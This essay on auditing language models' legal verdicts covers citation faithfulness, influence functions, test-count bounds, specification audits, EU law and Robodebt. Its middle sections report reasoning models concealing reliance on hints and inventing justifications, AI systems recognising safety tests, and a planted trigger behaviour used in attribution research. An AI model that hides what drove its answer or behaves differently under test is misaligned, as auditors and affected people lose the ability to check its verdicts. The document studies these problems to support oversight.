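*Cited but Not Consulted* tested whether a citation in a model's answer, such as "Under Article 33(1)", is evidence that the cited article determined the verdict. It used seven open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. In one task, the models decided whether the facts of a human rights case showed a violation of Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life. They then judged the same facts under Article 3, which prohibits torture. The prompt required them to name the authority they relied on.

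Across all tasks, models named the correct authority in 66.7 to 100 percent of answers. In the comparison of Articles 8 and 3, the verdict changed in 31.0 to 58.6 percent of cases. An unchanged verdict can be right, since some facts violate neither article. The researchers therefore also looked at contract questions where the right answer differed between two clauses. Correct answers to these would have required a changed verdict every time, but the models changed theirs in 50.0 to 66.7 percent of cases.

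These figures don't show that the models ignored the clauses. On the contract questions as a whole, the models were right only 57.7 to 76.7 percent of the time. If a model answers each of two such questions correctly with probability *a*, and its errors are independent, its two verdicts will differ with probability

a² + (1 − a)².

This gives 0.51 for the least accurate model and 0.64 for the most accurate, which is close to what the researchers found. Ordinary mistakes could therefore explain most of the missing changes. Each model also had only twelve such contract cases, and the models are much weaker than the best ones of late 2026. The practical warning still holds, because the models usually supplied a citation whether or not their verdicts depended on it.

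Research on written reasoning in general reports similar results. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that reasoning models mention their reliance on a hint less than 20 percent of the time. According to the survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026), models that receive the correct answer as a hint often invent a derivation for it without mentioning the hint. In the clinic's case, the hint could be a manager's note in the file that calls the breach "low-risk". The model might follow the note but justify its answer with a paragraph about encryption that doesn't mention the note.

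*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), however, reports that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer. An auditor can probably trust reasoning that counts the hours from Monday morning to Friday more than a paragraph on why a risk is unlikely, since a model could write such a paragraph in support of either verdict. Training doesn't necessarily make reasoning more trustworthy. For example, the reward that Hu and colleagues used for Compliance Reasoner did not depend on the cited article.

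Human reasons are also imperfect evidence. In the *Judge AI* experiment, judges mentioned the statute in 34 percent of their short explanations, compared with 76 percent for GPT, and they left out the sympathy that seemed to influence them. But the losing party can usually appeal a judge's decision, whatever the real reasons for it, while a person affected by a model's verdict can challenge it only if somebody has set up a way to do so.

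The auditor can change one fact at a time and run the model again instead of relying on its explanation. If changing only the date of the theft changes the verdict, the model is counting from the wrong event, even if its reasoning quotes the article correctly. The auditor should test several wordings of each version, since rewording alone sometimes changes a verdict.

### Tracing a verdict to training examples

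The auditor may also want to know which training examples led to the verdict. The exact method is to remove an example, retrain the model and see what changes, but nobody can afford to do this for every example. Influence functions estimate the effect without retraining:

I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here z is a training example, z′ is the answer being investigated, and L is the training loss, which is high when the model predicts the text badly. The gradient ∇L describes how small changes to the weights would affect that loss, and H describes how the gradient changes as the weights change. Roughly, the score is high when learning from z makes z′ more probable.

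Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, checked such estimates on small GPT-2-type models. They trained one model on a full text collection and another on the same collection without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact. If only the first model learned the pattern or fact, the method should rank the removed sentences near the top.

For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86 percent of the ten highest-ranked examples had the right pattern. For facts such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland, at most 35 percent of the top ten directly matched the fact. Most of the others were more loosely relevant, for example mentioning only one of the two names. For the clinic's verdict, a similar method might find much text about data breaches but miss the examples that taught the model when the 72 hours start.

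Tracing a behavior to the training that caused it is even harder after reinforcement learning. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026), a small Qwen model learned to answer the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT", and the experimenter knew which of the model's answers had earned a bonus for this. Several attribution methods did over four times better than chance at finding the training steps that contained those answers. But ranking the steps by the size of their training updates, which ignored the nonsense words, worked about as well. When the comparison was limited to the early steps that had changed the model at all, no method did much better than chance. Results for individual answers also varied from run to run.

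Retraining gave a much clearer result. In a closely matched earlier setup, Nautiyal removed the rewarded answers and retrained the model, which reduced the planted behaviour by 15 to 35 percentage points. Removing the same number of other answers had no effect. An auditor could do this with a small model, but would have to know which group of examples to suspect.

The estimates don't always predict the effect of such a removal. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies that found only a weak match in language models. Different methods can also disagree, and *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick the one that supports a desired claim. At present, tracing can give an auditor leads but not proof. Searching the training set for late notifications and reading their labels is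 simpler. A wrong label is worth correcting even if nobody can show that it caused a particular verdict.

### How many clean tests are enough

Kolt and colleagues distinguish probabilistic specifications from formal guarantees as two levels of assurance that a system complies with the law. An auditor who can only test the system on a sample of cases can support a probabilistic specification but not a formal guarantee.

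If a model breaks a rule at rate p, the chance that n independent tests are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln 0.05 / n ≈ 3/n.

If 300 tests turn up no violations, the auditor can say with 95 percent confidence that the violation rate is below about 1 percent. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 tests with no violations. For n tests, the upper bound on the rate is about 3/n if there are no violations, and a single violation raises it to about 4.7/n.

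The tests have to be independent, and 300,000 copies of the pharmacy story with different names would not be. They also have to resemble the cases the model will meet. If an exception arises in one case in 1,000, then 300,000 random tests contain only about 300 such cases, and the bound on the failure rate for the exception is 1 percent. Kolt and colleagues also cite evidence that AI systems can recognise safety tests, in which case clean results may not carry over to ordinary use.

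The calculation also assumes that the model grading the answers detects every violation. If it detects only half, the bound doubles to 6/n. If it wrongly flags one clean answer in 10,000, then 300,000 tests produce 30 false alarms for people to check. The auditor also has to repeat the tests whenever the developer retrains the audited model.

A small program is much easier to test. The Catala-style version of Article 33(1) takes three yes-or-no inputs and a number of hours. Over 720 hours (30 days), that gives 8 × 720 = 5,760 combinations, all of which a computer can run in moments.

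### An audit against developers' own rules

Outsiders have begun to test models against the specifications their developers publish. Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, extracted 1,003 obligations from eleven documents, including OpenAI's Model Spec and Claude's Constitution. They kept the obligations that an AI assistant could fulfil or violate in a single response or action. They then wrote four prompts for each, ranging from a direct request to one that pressed the model to break the rule, and used Claude Opus 4.5 to judge the answers.

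Claude Haiku violated the hard constraints in Anthropic's constitution in 0 of 88 tests, and Claude Sonnet in 3 of 87. GPT-4o violated the hard constraints in OpenAI's Model Spec in 58 of 160 tests. By the 3/n rule, Haiku's result is still compatible with a violation rate of up to 3.4 percent. The real bound is higher because the 88 tests cover only about 22 rules and so are not fully independent.

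Two things complicate the comparison between the companies. OpenAI's Model Spec seems to be harder to follow, since the two Claude models broke about 19 percent of its hard constraints. The version of GPT-4o was also 16 months older than the version of the Model Spec, so OpenAI could not have trained it on that text. GPT-5.5, which is newer than the document, still broke 31.7 percent of the hard constraints in a smaller test, compared with 41.5 percent for GPT-4o.

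The measured violation rate also depends on which model judges the answers. On a sample of the answers, GPT-4o's rate was 35.0 percent with Claude as judge, 22.5 percent with a Google model and 42.5 percent with an OpenAI model. Rhodes and Singer found that the ranking of models hardly changed between judges, so the ranking is more reliable than any single percentage. They also found that extraction tended to drop qualifications from the rules, which inflates the number of violations. If extraction dropped "where feasible" from Article 33(1), the resulting test would count some lawful late notifications as violations.

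Their method might not have covered Article 33(1). About 68 percent of the obligations in the developers' specifications passed the filter, but only 25 percent of those in financial conduct regulations did, because regulations mostly bind firms. Article 33(1) binds the clinic, not its software, so an auditor would have to test the clinic's whole process for handling a breach.

OpenAI's own test gives higher scores. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) reports that, across 596 prompts, GPT-4o complied in 72 percent of cases and GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87 percent. The prompts describe simple, everyday situations and aren't designed to trick the model, which probably explains part of the difference.

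A low score can also result from a flawed rule. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), an earlier audit of 16 models, describes answers that failed because they explained how to perform CPR. Under the Model Spec, models were supposed to prevent imminent harm, but also to give only generic safety advice. Chan warns that pressure to report good results could lead developers to make their specifications vaguer or leave out the difficult parts.

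### What the law requires

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives people the right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered the case of a woman who could not get a mobile phone contract for 10 euros a month because of an automated credit score. The scoring company told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and claimed the rest was a protected trade secret. A court-appointed expert in Vienna thought she needed much more to check the company's account, including the formula, her value for each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers.

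The judgment of 27 February 2025, which datenschutz-notizen quotes, entitles the person assessed to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that the explanation must be concise and intelligible, so merely handing over an algorithm is not enough. It may help to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the information to the regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

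The words "actually applied" are a problem for a company that uses a trained model, because the model's fluent explanation may not describe what produced the score, and the company may have no way of finding out. Tests that change one fact at a time fit the court's suggestion better. A company that uses Catala can base a plain-language explanation on the trace, though sending the code itself doesn't satisfy the court.

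This right would probably not cover the clinic's late notification, which is not an automated decision about a patient. But Article 33(5) requires the clinic to keep documentation that lets the regulator verify compliance, and Article 58 allows the regulator to demand any information it needs from the clinic.

The EU AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness or eligibility for public benefits. Article 12 requires these systems to record events automatically. Under Articles 19 and 26, the companies that supply and use them must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months.

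In July 2026 the EU postponed these duties by adopting *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026). Under the amended Article 113 of the AI Act, they apply to high-risk uses such as credit scoring from 2 December 2027, and to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law from 2 August 2028.

Article 86 gives people affected by certain high-risk systems a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. It is outside the postponed chapter, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but it will probably have little effect before December 2027 because it depends on that chapter's classification of high-risk systems. A breach-notification assistant is unlikely to count as high-risk. Even where the logging duty applies, an auditor cannot tell from a log of prompts and answers why the model gave an answer.

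### Robodebt and the limits of inspection

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows that a rule can be easy to inspect and still be unlawful. From 2015 to 2019, the government used the scheme to find people who had supposedly been overpaid benefits. The system divided a person's annual income, as recorded by the tax office, by 26 and treated the result as their income in every fortnight.

Suppose a student earned A$1,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the second half. The annual income is A$13,000, so the average is A$500 a fortnight. The system would flag A$500 of undeclared income in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits. The student would then have to prove otherwise, often with payslips from years before. OpenFisca also spreads a salary evenly over the months, which is convenient in a simulation but isn't evidence of what anyone earned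 in a particular month.

The method was easy to understand because it only required dividing by 26. Lawyers in the responsible department warned in 2014 that it did not fit the legislation, and from 2017 members of an appeals tribunal rejected debts based on it. The government kept using the method until late 2019, when it conceded a case in the Federal Court. By then the government had claimed more than A$1.7 billion from over 400,000 people. A royal commission condemned the scheme in 2023.

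An auditor could have rerun the calculation for every one of those debts and got the same result. The trace would have identified the rule, its version and the facts, but the rule did not match the law. Somebody has to compare the code with the statute, and somebody with the power to stop the system has to listen. The scheme's simplicity did help its critics, who could explain the error in a sentence. That would have been much harder with a model that produced similar debts for reasons nobody could identify.

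### An audit file for a trained model

A developer can't produce a replayable trace for a trained model, but can keep a file that makes its training and testing easier to check. For Article 33(1), the file might contain entries like these:

| Part of the file | Example |
|---|---|
| Map from provision to examples | 51 cases on the 72-hour limit, 40 on unlikely risks, none on "where feasible" |
| Annotators' reasons | Six of ten lawyers would notify, four because of the health data and two because nobody knows who has the files |
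| Held-out tests | 300 pairs of cases that differ only in when the clinic became aware, with the result for each pair |
| Versions | The text of the article, the training set, the model's weights and the grading model, each with a date |

The map from clauses to training examples is useful mainly for finding clauses that no example covers. If no example covers "where feasible", an auditor knows to test the model on a case such as a clinic whose systems were down all week. The map also shows which cases need new labels after an amendment. The annotators' reasons show where a verdict depended on judgement. Held-out tests must use cases that the developer never used in training, so both cases in a pair have to be kept out of the training data.

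The file could also include entries based on Chan's proposals for model specifications, such as the reason for leaving any behaviour untested, a record of serious violations and the developer's response to them, and the name of the employee responsible for compliance. Chan acknowledges that such reports may be hard for outsiders to verify and that details of the training data may be commercially sensitive. Developers could handle the second problem as the Court of Justice handled trade secrets, by giving the regulator the full file and everyone else a shorter version.

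The clinic should keep its own record of each decision, with the facts it entered, the text of the article in the prompt, the model version, the answer, and any change a person made. For the Friday notification, the auditor could then rerun the case on the archived model, check how that model performed on the held-out pairs about awareness, and ask the employee who entered 09:00 on Monday what they based that time on.
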